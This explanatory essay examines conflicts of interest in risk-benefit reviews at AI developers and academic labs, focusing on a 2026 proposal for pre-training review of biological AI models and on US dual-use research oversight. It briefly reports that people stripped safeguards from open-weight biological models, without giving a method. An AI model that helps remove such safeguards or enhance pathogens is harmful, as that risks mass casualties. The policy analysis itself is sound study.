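# Conflicts of interest in risk-benefit review at commercial AI developers and academic labs

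## What a risk-benefit review is and how a conflict of interest enters it

A risk-benefit review of an AI model is a structured judgement of whether the model's expected benefits justify its risks and which safeguards it needs. It takes place before training or before release. Medicine has used similar reviews for decades. A hospital that wants to test a new drug on volunteers first submits its plan to an institutional review board, a committee that can delay or stop the trial. Most of the board's members are hospital staff, and some come from outside.

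AI developers adopted the practice later. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before the company develops it further or releases it. University laboratories rely on a looser mix of funders' rules, ethics committees and the judgement of the principal investigator, the academic who leads a project, holds its grant and is responsible for it.

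At both commercial developers and academic labs, reviewers often benefit from approving the work. A company loses revenue each week it delays the release of a finished model. If a professor pauses a project for review, a rival group may publish first.

### Four decisions

Someone has to decide whether a project needs a review by applying a criterion, such as the kind of data in the training set or the amount of computing power. If that person wants the project to go ahead quickly, they can describe it so that it falls just outside the criterion, or raise the question only after training, when the group has already spent the money.

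The reviewers then score risk and benefit. A harm that has never happened has no accident rate, so its score depends on choices: which misuse scenarios to consider, how hard the testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and how much to discount a risk because similar information is already public. Scoring benefits takes at least as much judgement. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome can make a defensible choice at each point and still arrive at a total that no neutral reviewer would have reached.

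The next step is choosing safeguards. Most of them have drawbacks for the developer, since filters that refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones, and limiting access to vetted users shrinks the market. An interested party will tend to judge the least burdensome safeguard to be adequate.

Finally, someone decides whether to proceed. At a company this is usually an executive, who can accept a risk the reviewers flagged, or announce a release date before the review ends, so that the reviewers have to finish by then.

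### Avoidance and downplaying

A conflict of interest can defeat a review in two ways that call for different remedies. In avoidance, nobody submits the project for review, or somebody submits it too late for the review to matter. In downplaying, the reviewers score the risks too low or the benefits too high, or someone above them overrules their findings.

Researchers can avoid a review without lying. In a hypothetical case, a university group plans to train a model on the genetic sequences of viruses. Its funder requires a review of any project that aims to predict how well a virus spreads between people. The principal investigator thinks of the model as a general research tool and describes it that way on the form, and nobody outside the group reads further. The project goes ahead without a review, and the finished model predicts spread quite well.

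A possible real case of downplaying comes from medicine. In *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug*, McKinney and Korn (2005) debated whether universities should run trials of products in which they hold a financial interest. They began with the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy young man who had volunteered for a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia. McKinney writes that in retrospect there were many clues to problems with the virus that carried the gene, and that neither the investigator nor the institution pursued them. A lawyer, Alan Milstein, argued that an investment worth millions of dollars had blinded both. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on that claim, and it is less well established than the neglect itself.

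Any collection of known cases will probably include too few instances of avoidance, because avoidance often leaves no record, whereas downplaying leaves a document with scores that a later reader can dispute.

### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, drew on his work in 2009 and defined a conflict as circumstances that create "a risk" of such influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). In an AI review, the primary interest is safety, and the secondary interests are money, career advancement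 and being first.

Two consequences of this definition matter for AI. First, a conflict exists whether or not it changes anyone's decision, so pointing one out does not accuse the person who has it. Second, secondary interests are mostly legitimate. Companies may want revenue and scientists may want recognition. The problem starts when these interests outweigh the primary interest in a decision where they should weigh less.

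The definition also leaves out some similar conflicts, such as what the National Academies chapter calls a conflict of obligation, in which two interests both have a fair claim to come first. For example, a model might help chemists find new medicines but also help someone make a poison, and weighing one against the other is part of a reviewer's job. In practice, a conflict of interest can be hard to tell apart from this kind of conflict because revenue and public benefit usually rise together. A reviewer can defend the company's income by citing the patients a model would help, perhaps without noticing that they are doing so.

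People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should look at their record or at the decision itself. The National Academies committee answered the first point by saying that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It answered the second by saying that the people who depend on a decision often can't judge it, and that competent judges may be able to assess it only after the damage is done. The second answer seems especially strong for AI, where much of the evidence is inside the company.

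### Whether career pressure counts

Almost everyone accepts that owning shares in the company creates a conflict of interest. People disagree about whether wanting a promotion, a grant or a famous result does too, and the answer determines whether academic labs have the same problem as companies or a milder one.

The Institute of Medicine counted professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests. It still thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money, because money is easier to measure and therefore easier to regulate fairly. It did not claim that money corrupts more than other interests do. MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, also list promotion and success in competing for research funding among the powerful influences on physicians.

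Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, disagree. They think that labelling every interest a conflict makes conflicts look universal and therefore hopeless, and takes attention away from industry money, for which the evidence of bias is strongest. They offer rules of thumb for telling the two apart:

- A person can in principle get rid of a conflict. An investigator can sell shares but cannot shed a disciplinary training.
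- A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Sponsorship favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist in search of glory may find it on either side of a question.
- A conflict can reach well beyond one individual, as tobacco money did when it distorted a whole body of research.

They also point to a drawback of the wider definition, citing an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had excluded from advisory committees over "intellectual" conflicts. Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the excluded experts had supported the product.

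This is a good argument about who should sit on a panel, since biologists should not be barred from reviewing biological models because they hold views on biology. It is much weaker for a principal investigator who decides whether his or her own project needs a review. The direction of the pressure is then easy to predict, because the grant, the next grant and the publication all give the investigator reasons to go ahead. The pressure is also removable in the relevant sense, because the institution can give the decision to somebody else while the investigator keeps the career. Bero and Grundy accept reorganised roles and outside oversight as remedies for conflicts that arise from personal relationships. An academic's ambition fits the test of reach least well, although many labs under the same pressure may make the same error without a sponsor to coordinate them. On balance, career and funding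 pressure looks like a conflict of interest when people judge their own projects, but like an ordinary interest when they judge the field at large.

The academic and commercial cases also overlap. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of more than 10,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Of the papers whose authors had only academic affiliations, roughly 15–20% named a company in their acknowledgements. Three papers in the full set included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The search matched company names and set phrases, so it could not distinguish a large grant from a small favour, and conference rules may have changed since.

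### Why a conflict works on honest people

Experiments from the 1990s suggest that hiring honest people would not be enough to remedy conflicts of interest, because conflicts can influence honest people too.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, had pairs of people play the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony, and both knew the pages were the same. Each then guessed what a judge had awarded ($30,560) and earned a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. In the 1995 version, as described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some players learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guess.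 Players who knew their side from the start settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of the research, attributes the bias in players' estimates to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people read the file as advocates and estimate the award accordingly.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) repeated the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students to test a remedy. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs guessed an award $21,783 higher, on average, than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among students who first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the group's earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect. People who heard the warning expected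 their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune.

Doctors seem to reason in much the same way. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Sunita Sah of Cornell University reports that physicians deny being influenced by industry incentives but suspect that other physicians are. She adds that a strong sense of professionalism may guard against deliberate corruption but does not prevent unintended bias. It can even make matters worse, because people who trust their own self-control accept more conflicts and correct for them less.

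The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call their replication successful, partly because the way players weighed the legal arguments fully explained the link between knowing one's side early and failing to settle. The remedy is also uncertain. Landeo's (2014) review of the field, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, concludes that the bias generally survives both experience and attempts to correct it, so the success with listing weaknesses looks more like a promising exception than an established remedy.

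None of these experiments involved AI safety reviewers, and a half-hour game for course credit is very different from a job at a company. It seems reasonable to infer the direction of the bias from them, but not its size. Safety reviewers are probably worse placed than the students to discover their errors. The students' guesses could be checked against a judge's figure, but a reviewer who rates a one-in-a-thousand danger as one in ten thousand will almost always see nothing go wrong, which won't reveal the mistake.

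### When a review pays, and for whom

Even a developer with perfectly accurate estimates may have good private reasons to skip a review that everybody else would want. A small calculation shows why. It uses these quantities:

- p, the chance that the model causes a serious harm, and L, the size of the loss if it does
- r, the share of that risk which the review removes
- s, the share of the loss that falls on the developer through lawsuits, fines or lost customers
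- C, the direct cost of the review, and D, the days of delay it causes
- v, what a day is worth to the developer, and w, what it is worth to society as a whole

Without a review the expected loss is p·L. The review removes a share r of it, so society gains p·r·L and pays the direct cost plus the cost of waiting. Society should want the review when

p·r·L > C + D·w

The developer bears only a share s of any loss, and counts the delay at its own price. It will choose the review when

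p·r·s·L > C + D·v

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.1%, L is $10 billion, r is 50% and s is 5%. Suppose also that the review's total cost is $1 million, the same for society and the developer (a direct cost of $200,000 plus eight days of delay at $100,000 a day). The expected loss is $10 million. The review removes half of it, so it is worth $5 million to society, five times its cost. It is worth only 5% of that to the developer, or $250,000, which is a quarter of its cost, so a rational developer skips it.

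With the other numbers fixed, a review benefits society whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.02%, but it benefits the developer only above 0.4%. For projects between those two figures, the developer's private interest conflicts with the public's. The gap narrows as s, the developer's share of the loss, rises. At 20%, the developer's threshold falls to 0.1%, so it breaks even on reviewing the example project. The two thresholds meet only when the developer bears the whole loss (s = 100%).

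A competitor can widen the gap so far that liability can't close it. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, so that each day of delay costs the developer $1 million in lost customers. Most of those customers get much the same service from the rival, so each day of delay still costs society only $100,000. The review now costs the developer $8.2 million. Even if the developer had to pay for all of any loss (s = 100%), the review would save it only $5 million, so it would still decide against the review.

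Self-serving bias adds to this problem because the developer usually estimates p and r itself. If it honestly believes that the chance of harm is half what it really is, the private value of the review falls from $0.25 million to $0.125 million. The bias can also affect s, because a company that expects the courts to side with it will plan for a smaller share of the loss than it may end up paying. Landeo describes a model of lawsuits that she and two co-authors built, in which potential defendants with self-serving beliefs spend less on preventing accidents, and accidents become more likely.

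Avoidance and downplaying differ in the same terms. A developer that avoids the review escapes everything on the right-hand side, both the cost and the delay. A developer that downplays the findings pays for a review but keeps r close to zero, since a finding that changes nothing removes no risk. A rule that makes reviews compulsory without changing s or v may therefore lead developers to switch from avoidance to downplaying.

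The opposite error is possible when a day is worth more to society than to the developer (w above v). An academic group that gives away a useful medical model earns nothing from the patients it helps, and its loss from a week's delay may be trivial. McKinney made a similar point about drug trials, where he thought that forcing universities to hand their inventors' trials to outside institutions would slow development significantly and add little safety if oversight was already good. Korn replied that routine testing by institutions with a financial interest breeds public distrust, a harm that a calculation of days and dollars can easily leave out.

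Suppose w is $1 million a day in the invented example. The review then costs society $8.2 million and prevents an expected loss of only $5 million, so society is better off without it. A developer that values its own time at $100,000 a day will skip the review, which is the better choice for society even though the developer doesn't make it for that reason. The developer will run a review that society would not want only if v is very low. At $5,000 a day, the review costs the developer $0.24 million, just under the $0.25 million it saves. An academic group with no rival and no deadline might have a v that low.

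## The 2026 proposal to review biological AI models before training

Biological AI models learn mainly from data such as DNA sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Most of them help scientists study proteins or design medicines, but a few could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a risk-benefit review of those few before anyone trains them. The five authors, who work at Johns Hopkins University, set out the review step by step and acknowledge that conflicts of interest could undermine it.

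### Why before training

Most of the debate about making biological models safer concerns tests and safeguards for finished models. Hanke and colleagues think these often come too late, because many developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, so the developer can no longer withdraw the model, add safeguards or see how people use it.

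Users can also undo safeguards after a model's release. The developers of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports that within weeks, other scientists had trained the published weights further on benign viruses that infect humans. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank, says her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to strip the safeguards from several open-weight models.

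An early review has practical advantages too. Developers can still leave dangerous data out of the training set, and they can budget for other safeguards in advance. Hanke and colleagues also consider it fairer to tell a laboratory what it must do at the start than to impose conditions when the laboratory is ready to publish.

The drawback is that reviewers have to predict what a model will be able to do. They can realistically do this for many biological models, because developers build them for a specific purpose. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict which viral mutations would evade immunity. Prediction is harder for broad "foundation" models, which users adapt to many tasks.

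To show how little developers do now, Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse. The survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% had documented safeguards, but over half of that group were large general language models of the kind behind chatbots. Excluding these language models, the share is 1.4%. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were also language models.

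Most biological models pose no substantial risk and may need no safeguards, so these figures don't show that nearly all developers were careless. Epoch AI also counted only documented safeguards and did not test whether they worked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises an analysis with a more worrying result. It assessed 57 leading biological tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly its developers had shared it. If developers were routinely weighing risk before release, one would expect the more dangerous tools to be less open.

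### The five components

Under the proposal, a model needs a review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting which changes would help a virus spread, or if they plan to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed the capabilities of concern in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, drawing on American rules for laboratory research.

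Hanke and colleagues propose that at a university, the principal investigator should flag the project, and an institutional review board should then support the investigator. Funders should also start a review if a grant application seems to need one. At a company, an ethics board and internal guidelines should set the requirements. The process would be voluntary at first, and compulsory later if it proves effective and feasible. People who want to build the model therefore have most of the discretion at this stage. They also have wide latitude in interpreting "reasonably anticipated", since even experts apply the phrase differently.

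Reviewers then score the risk. The score should be higher if the model is likely to have several capabilities of concern, if these are severe, and if they extend to many pathogens. It should also be higher if the model is likely to outperform public ones or if the developers plan to release it openly. Planned safeguards should lower it. The proposal doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, so the reviewers decide.

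Reviewers also depend on the developer for much of their information. An investigator who promised a funder an excellent model has a reason to tell the reviewers that it will probably be mediocre. Hanke and colleagues partly close this loophole by asking researchers to assume they will meet their own goals.

Nobody has a settled way to measure the benefits of a biological model. Hanke and colleagues suggest adapting a RAND tool designed for laboratory research, which reviewers use to score expected improvements in areas such as vaccines, diagnostics and early warning of outbreaks. Under their proposal, developers should identify a clear near-term public-health use, and reviewers should ask whether a less risky approach would bring similar benefits. But the developer makes the case for the project, and reviewers may not find out for years whether a promised vaccine was realistic.

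The reviewers reach an overall assessment by combining the two scores with considerations that are hard to quantify. Hanke and colleagues offer no formula or cut-off and leave these to future expert groups. Until they exist, each review body decides for itself how much medical benefit justifies a given risk of a pandemic.

Finally, the reviewers recommend safeguards that fit the risk. They can advise developers to leave sensitive data out of training, to keep the model on a server that screens requests, or to give only vetted users access. As a last resort, they can recommend that nobody build the model. The developer can decline any of this advice as long as the process is voluntary.

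The reviewers can also ask for an "if-then" commitment, in which the developer promises to restrict access if the finished model exceeds a certain threshold in testing. This seems especially useful against conflicts of interest because the developer makes the promise before spending most of the money and before knowing the result, although somebody still has to run the test honestly.

### Training data as a trigger

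Hanke and colleagues note that a trigger based on training data requires less subjective judgement than one based on expected capability. It also leaves less room for a conflict of interest. A funder or auditor can check a list of datasets against the files, but nobody else can observe what an investigator expects a model to do, and a later claim that the result was a surprise is hard to disprove. An investigator who is sincerely optimistic can avoid the capability trigger, whereas avoiding the data trigger requires either lying about the data or leaving it out of training, and leaving it out probably makes the model safer.

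The evidence for that last step comes from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which cites protein and DNA models that did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers excluded viral data. The trigger uses the paper's scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 (the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions) to 4 (data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous). Under the 2026 proposal, any data from levels 1 to 4 would trigger a review.

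The scale still depends on judgment, because each level from 1 upwards covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things, the same phrase that made the capability criterion so flexible. The examples under each level are more concrete, and Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to turn them into precise rules about virus families, data types and quantities. Even then, principal investigators would classify their own data first, and a committee would check the classification.

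The data criterion could also apply to far too many models. Level 1 includes the structures of proteins from viruses that infect animals or plants, and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, contains many of these. Epoch AI found the archive in the training data of 159 of the 1,009 models whose datasets it could identify, or about 16%. Some of those developers may have used only part of it, but many harmless models could still need review if the criterion is read literally. The criterion could be limited to newly created data, as in the rules Bloomfield and colleagues designed, but it would then miss a dangerous model built from old data.

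Some dangerous models may be trained without any listed data. In discussing tests for AI models, Pannu and colleagues argue that lists of pathogens set clear boundaries but adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. The same is probably true of lists of data. It therefore makes sense to keep both criteria, because the data criterion can catch models whose own investigators underestimate them, and the capability criterion can catch models that the list misses.

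### One model, two reviewers

Suppose a university group plans a model that predicts which mutations would let a family of viruses escape existing vaccines. The group wants to help vaccine makers prepare, and intends to publish the weights. An investigator with no stake in the project would flag it, because the model's whole purpose is to predict escape. One with a stake might see the model as a general research tool and decide that the capability criterion doesn't apply. The data criterion would still apply, but it would lead to a review only if the investigator acknowledged that it applied or someone else looked at the data.

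Suppose the project does reach a reviewer, who gives each item 1 to 5 points and recommends restricted access if the risks score higher than the benefits. This scoring system is invented for the example because the proposal has none.

| Item | Disinterested reviewer | Interested reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the capability | 4 | 3 |
| Likelihood that the model will have it | 4 | 3 |
| Range of viruses it covers | 4 | 3 |
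| Advance on models already public | 3 | 2 |
| **Total risk** | **15** | **11** |
| Size of the health benefit | 4 | 5 |
| Speed of the benefit | 3 | 4 |
| Improvement on existing methods | 3 | 4 |
| Lack of a safer alternative | 2 | 3 |
| **Total benefit** | **12** | **16** |

The interested reviewer moves each score by only one point, but the recommendation changes from restricted access to open publication.

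Real reviewers disagree by much more than one point. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from a student competition. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five values on the scale. On average, two experts who had read the same file agreed on only 60% of the eight possible safeguards. Disagreement was probably greater than in practice, because the reviewers worked alone, couldn't ask the project teams questions, and were assessing borderline cases. Even so, a reviewer with a conflict of interest could bias every score and still stay well within the range that honest reviewers give.

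However, Greene and colleagues also found that participants who were more excited about a project, or thought it more beneficial, did not rate its risks significantly lower. Enthusiasm for the science may therefore distort risk ratings less than one would expect. But the participants had no grant or publication at stake, and such a small sample could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Remedies for downplaying and for avoidance

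Hanke and colleagues discuss conflicts of interest in a paragraph on the limitations of their proposal. They write that review bodies may avoid conducting reviews or exaggerate the benefits. Companies may put commercial interests ahead of a review that delays development or diverts resources. Principal investigators may decide not to flag a model if they expect to lose resources or future funding because of a review. Hanke and colleagues call aligning these incentives central to making reviews work, but don't explain there how to do it.

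The proposal's more concrete remedies address inconsistency between reviewers. It recommends standard criteria with examples to anchor the scores, reviewer training, and at least two independent reviewers for each case. It also recommends an anonymised registry of past decisions, so that reviewers can see how their peers handled similar models.

These measures would probably reduce the downplaying of risks. If the reviewers of the imaginary vaccine model had an anchoring example with a severity of 4, a reviewer with a conflict of interest would have to explain giving the model a 3. A registry could show that some models scored much lower than similar ones, although anonymity might make it hard to trace the low scores to one institution.

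Adding a second reviewer offers limited protection. Two employees of the same company may share the same interest, and even two disinterested reviewers may both miss a serious objection. In the study by Greene and colleagues, 2 of 8 experts wanted to stop one project and 1 of 8 wanted to stop another. They estimated that a random panel of five experts would include nobody who wanted to stop the project 24% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. The same calculation for a panel of two gives 56% and 77%. Estimates based on eight people are rough, but a panel picked by the developer could be even less likely than a random one to include someone who wants to stop the project.

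These remedies do little about avoidance, because they all start after someone has submitted a project. A model that nobody flagged won't appear in the registry, and anonymity would make it hard to find the gaps by comparing the registry with a list of published models.

The proposal's best protection against avoidance of review is the funder's power to start one itself. A funder that asks every applicant for a list of training data doesn't have to rely on the investigator's view of the risks. This doesn't help with companies that finance their own models. Compulsory screening might, but American rules from July 2026 generally exempt purely computational work (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026), even though they require federally funded institutions to evaluate all their life-science research (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function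 Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

### Objections to the proposal

Some scientists think controls belong at the later step where a company turns a digital design into physical DNA, because the design is harmless by itself. Chan and colleagues report that AI currently helps people more with digital tasks than with physical ones, and that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. Bloomfield and colleagues replied in 2024 that no country legally required DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and that even compulsory screening would not stop every malicious buyer. RAND favours obstacles at every stage from information to attack. The need for laboratory skill is a good reason to review only the most worrying models, but it doesn't show that reviewing those is pointless.

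Most biological models probably fall far below the 0.02% chance of serious harm at which review began to benefit society in the earlier invented example, so a broad trigger would waste time on them. Hanke and colleagues accept this and want triggers to be highly selective.

Reviews could also be slow, since few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to conduct them. Giving the job to existing review boards without more staff could make all their reviews worse. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. They want a guaranteed response time for data classification, and a right of appeal. A similar guarantee for model reviews would limit delays and so give investigators less reason to avoid review. It might also encourage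 overworked reviewers to approve projects just to meet the deadline.

The objection about displacement is harder to assess. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews might push development towards countries or institutions with poor oversight, which could increase the total risk. They don't cite a case of this, and the evidence on how easily developers could move is mixed. In a 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues found that 83% of 59 publications on biological models had an author based in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and that 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power had a US-based author. Rules in a few countries would therefore have covered most of the leading work.

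Since then, the field may have become harder to contain. The wider analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries. In the Epoch AI survey, 29% of the models with known developers came from international collaborations, and some of those groups could presumably ask a foreign partner to do the training. If the rules applied only to public grants, a researcher might not even need to go abroad, because a private company could take over the project.

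Displacement seems a better argument for quick reviews and rules that cover private developers than for no reviews. Few groups would move abroad to avoid a two-week wait. The objection is also weak while reviews are voluntary, because a developer who dislikes them can decline.

### The 2024 argument against relying on volunteers

Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby, three of the five people who wrote the 2026 proposal, also co-wrote the 2024 article in *Science*. In that article, Bloomfield and colleagues took a harder line, arguing that "voluntary risk assessment of new biological models will not be sufficient". They wrote that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and that model developers lack biosecurity expertise and a standard method for evaluating risk. They compared biological models with medical trials and live Ebola virus, where society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone.

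They wanted a US federal agency to have the power to require independent evaluations of certain models before release, and to impose safeguards if necessary. The rules would apply to both companies and universities. The developer would not control the evaluation, but it would come too late to change the training data. The 2026 proposal reaches developers while they can still change the data, but at first it lets people who may have a stake in the project decide whether to review it. Governments could combine the two, with an early review of the plans and an outside evaluation before anyone publishes the weights.

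The 2024 article also supports the case for a trigger based on data. It proposed covering models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very high computing power (for example, more than 10^26 operations), as well as models trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data. The largest biological training runs for which Epoch AI had estimates used about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that example threshold, so in practice the rule would have depended on the data criterion.

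Hanke and colleagues hope that a voluntary phase will show whether reviews are worth making compulsory, but the laboratories that volunteer will probably be ones that already take misuse seriously or lose little by waiting. A trial with them could show whether the forms are clear and the reviews quick, and help develop the standard method that was missing in 2024. It would be poor evidence of how an investigator behaves when a rival is about to publish.

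## Dual-use research in the United States: investigators who must flag their own projects

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but its results could also help someone cause serious harm. In biology, American rules have long relied on scientists to report such projects themselves, much as the 2026 proposal would rely on investigators to flag their own AI models. The biology rules cover microbes and toxins, but the scientists who must report face pressures similar to those on AI investigators.

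### From the investigator to the department

Until recently, two overlapping sets of federal rules applied. One covered certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins. The other, a 2017 framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which could probably spread widely and cause severe disease, and which someone has made more transmissible or virulent.

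The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described how a proposal moved through this system in two reports, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026):

1. The investigator writes the proposal and must identify any dual-use research of concern on the listed agents.
2. A university committee reviews the project. A biosafety committee checks containment, and an "institutional review entity" assesses the risk of misuse. The same people may serve on both.
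3. The funding agency decides whether the 2017 framework applies. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) most involved in this research, a programme officer reads the proposal first and an internal committee decides whether to refer it.
4. A group of HHS officials weighs risks against benefits and makes a recommendation, which the funding agency doesn't have to follow.

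The HHS group can review only what a funding agency refers to it, and the agency depends heavily on what the investigator wrote. Universities and agencies also have stakes in the research. A university receives the grant money and shares credit for the results. NIAID exists to support research on infectious disease, and its own committee decides which of its prospective grants need outside scrutiny. But GAO did not list a lack of independence among the framework's shortcomings, and NIAID instructed its staff in guidance to refer a project when in doubt.

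### Four referrals by July 2025

Between 2017 and September 2022, the HHS group reviewed three proposals, all from NIAID and all about influenza. Two were bird flu projects that had begun in 2013. The government had halted them in 2014, when it paused funding for experiments expected to make certain viruses more dangerous, and the HHS group let them continue in 2018. The group found the third proposal, the only new one, acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that the framework didn't cover.

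By July 2025 the total had reached four projects. GAO later reported that researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable and that the fourth received no funding. Reviewers at the final stage therefore don't appear to have approved projects automatically. If conflicts of interest weakened the system, they probably did so earlier, when somebody had to decide whether a project needed federal review.

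It is hard to say how many referrals there should have been. NIH officials told GAO that they supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents, but studying a dangerous pathogen does not necessarily mean enhancing it. The two funding pauses are a closer comparison. NIH identified 21 projects that fell under the 2014 pause. In 2025, when a presidential order used a broader definition, officials paused 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some scientists thought the second pause included harmless work, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The number of projects considered worrying seems to depend heavily on who defines the category and how.

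The 2017 framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but did not define the phrase. One expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain". On either reading, an investigator who put the chance at 40% could decide that the framework didn't apply. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. GAO recommended a written standard in 2023, and HHS had not produced one by December 2025.

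The benefits are also disputed. Four of eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said such research had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed. A reviewer who wants a project to go ahead can therefore find respectable support for a high benefit score.

The record therefore shows few referrals and an unclear criterion, but not why the referrals were few. Investigators may have hidden risky projects or misjudged them. They may also have avoided such work because they expected a review, which would count as a success for the framework. Or the definition may have covered very little, since it excluded natural pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine production. Distinguishing these explanations would require information about the projects that didn't reach review.

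### Boston University's coronavirus experiment

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, about an experiment with a hybrid coronavirus. They wanted to know why the Omicron variant seemed to make people less ill than the original strain. The paper acknowledged five NIH grants. Catherine Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIAID had not known the work involved a hybrid strain and planned to look into the project.

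The case for telling NIAID in advance is that the experiment may have needed departmental review. Syra Madad, a member of the federal advisory board on biosecurity, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of the *New York Times* that the study certainly looked to her as if it met the criteria for that review. Other experts agreed that it should have had a more rigorous evaluation. NIAID had also supported the laboratory's earlier work, and it couldn't judge whether the framework applied to an experiment it didn't know about.

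The university said that the experiments were exempt from the extra review because it had paid for them itself, and that the paper credited NIAID only for helping to develop tools and platforms (*Scientific American*, *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*). The team's director also denied any duty to notify NIAID, though he told the news site STAT that the rules were "a murky world". The virologist Jesse Bloom considered the experiment relatively low-risk because newer variants had already displaced both strains used in the hybrid. Some scientists thought that a federal review would probably have approved it.

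NIH (2022) then wrote to the university on October 20, asking why the preprint cited five grants and how each one related to the experiments. It told the university to use its professional judgement about whether the citations were right, and gave it five days. The university's head of research, Gloria Waters (2022), replied that the researchers should not have cited three of the grants, because the work neither arose from them nor fell within their scope. She defended the other two citations, which were for equipment. *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*, published on the university's own news site, The Brink, reports that the university confirmed it had funded the study and that the researchers would correct the citations.

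Waters may well have been right about the grants, but her employer had a stake in the answer, since NIH funding would have undermined its main defence. NIH also had a stake, because funding the experiment would have meant that its own institute had missed a project that arguably needed review. Since both institutions were better off if NIH had not paid, their exchange of letters is weak evidence that an impartial auditor would have agreed.

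Researchers also have mixed incentives when citing grants. A citation shows the funder that its money produced a result, but on a paper about a risky experiment it can also suggest that the funder's rules applied. Nothing in the letters shows that these incentives led the Boston team to cite the grants or leave NIAID uninformed. The team's reading of the rules was at least plausible, because the 2017 framework covered proposals for HHS funding. Whether an experiment needed federal review could therefore depend on which account paid for it.

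### The mpox proposal at NIH

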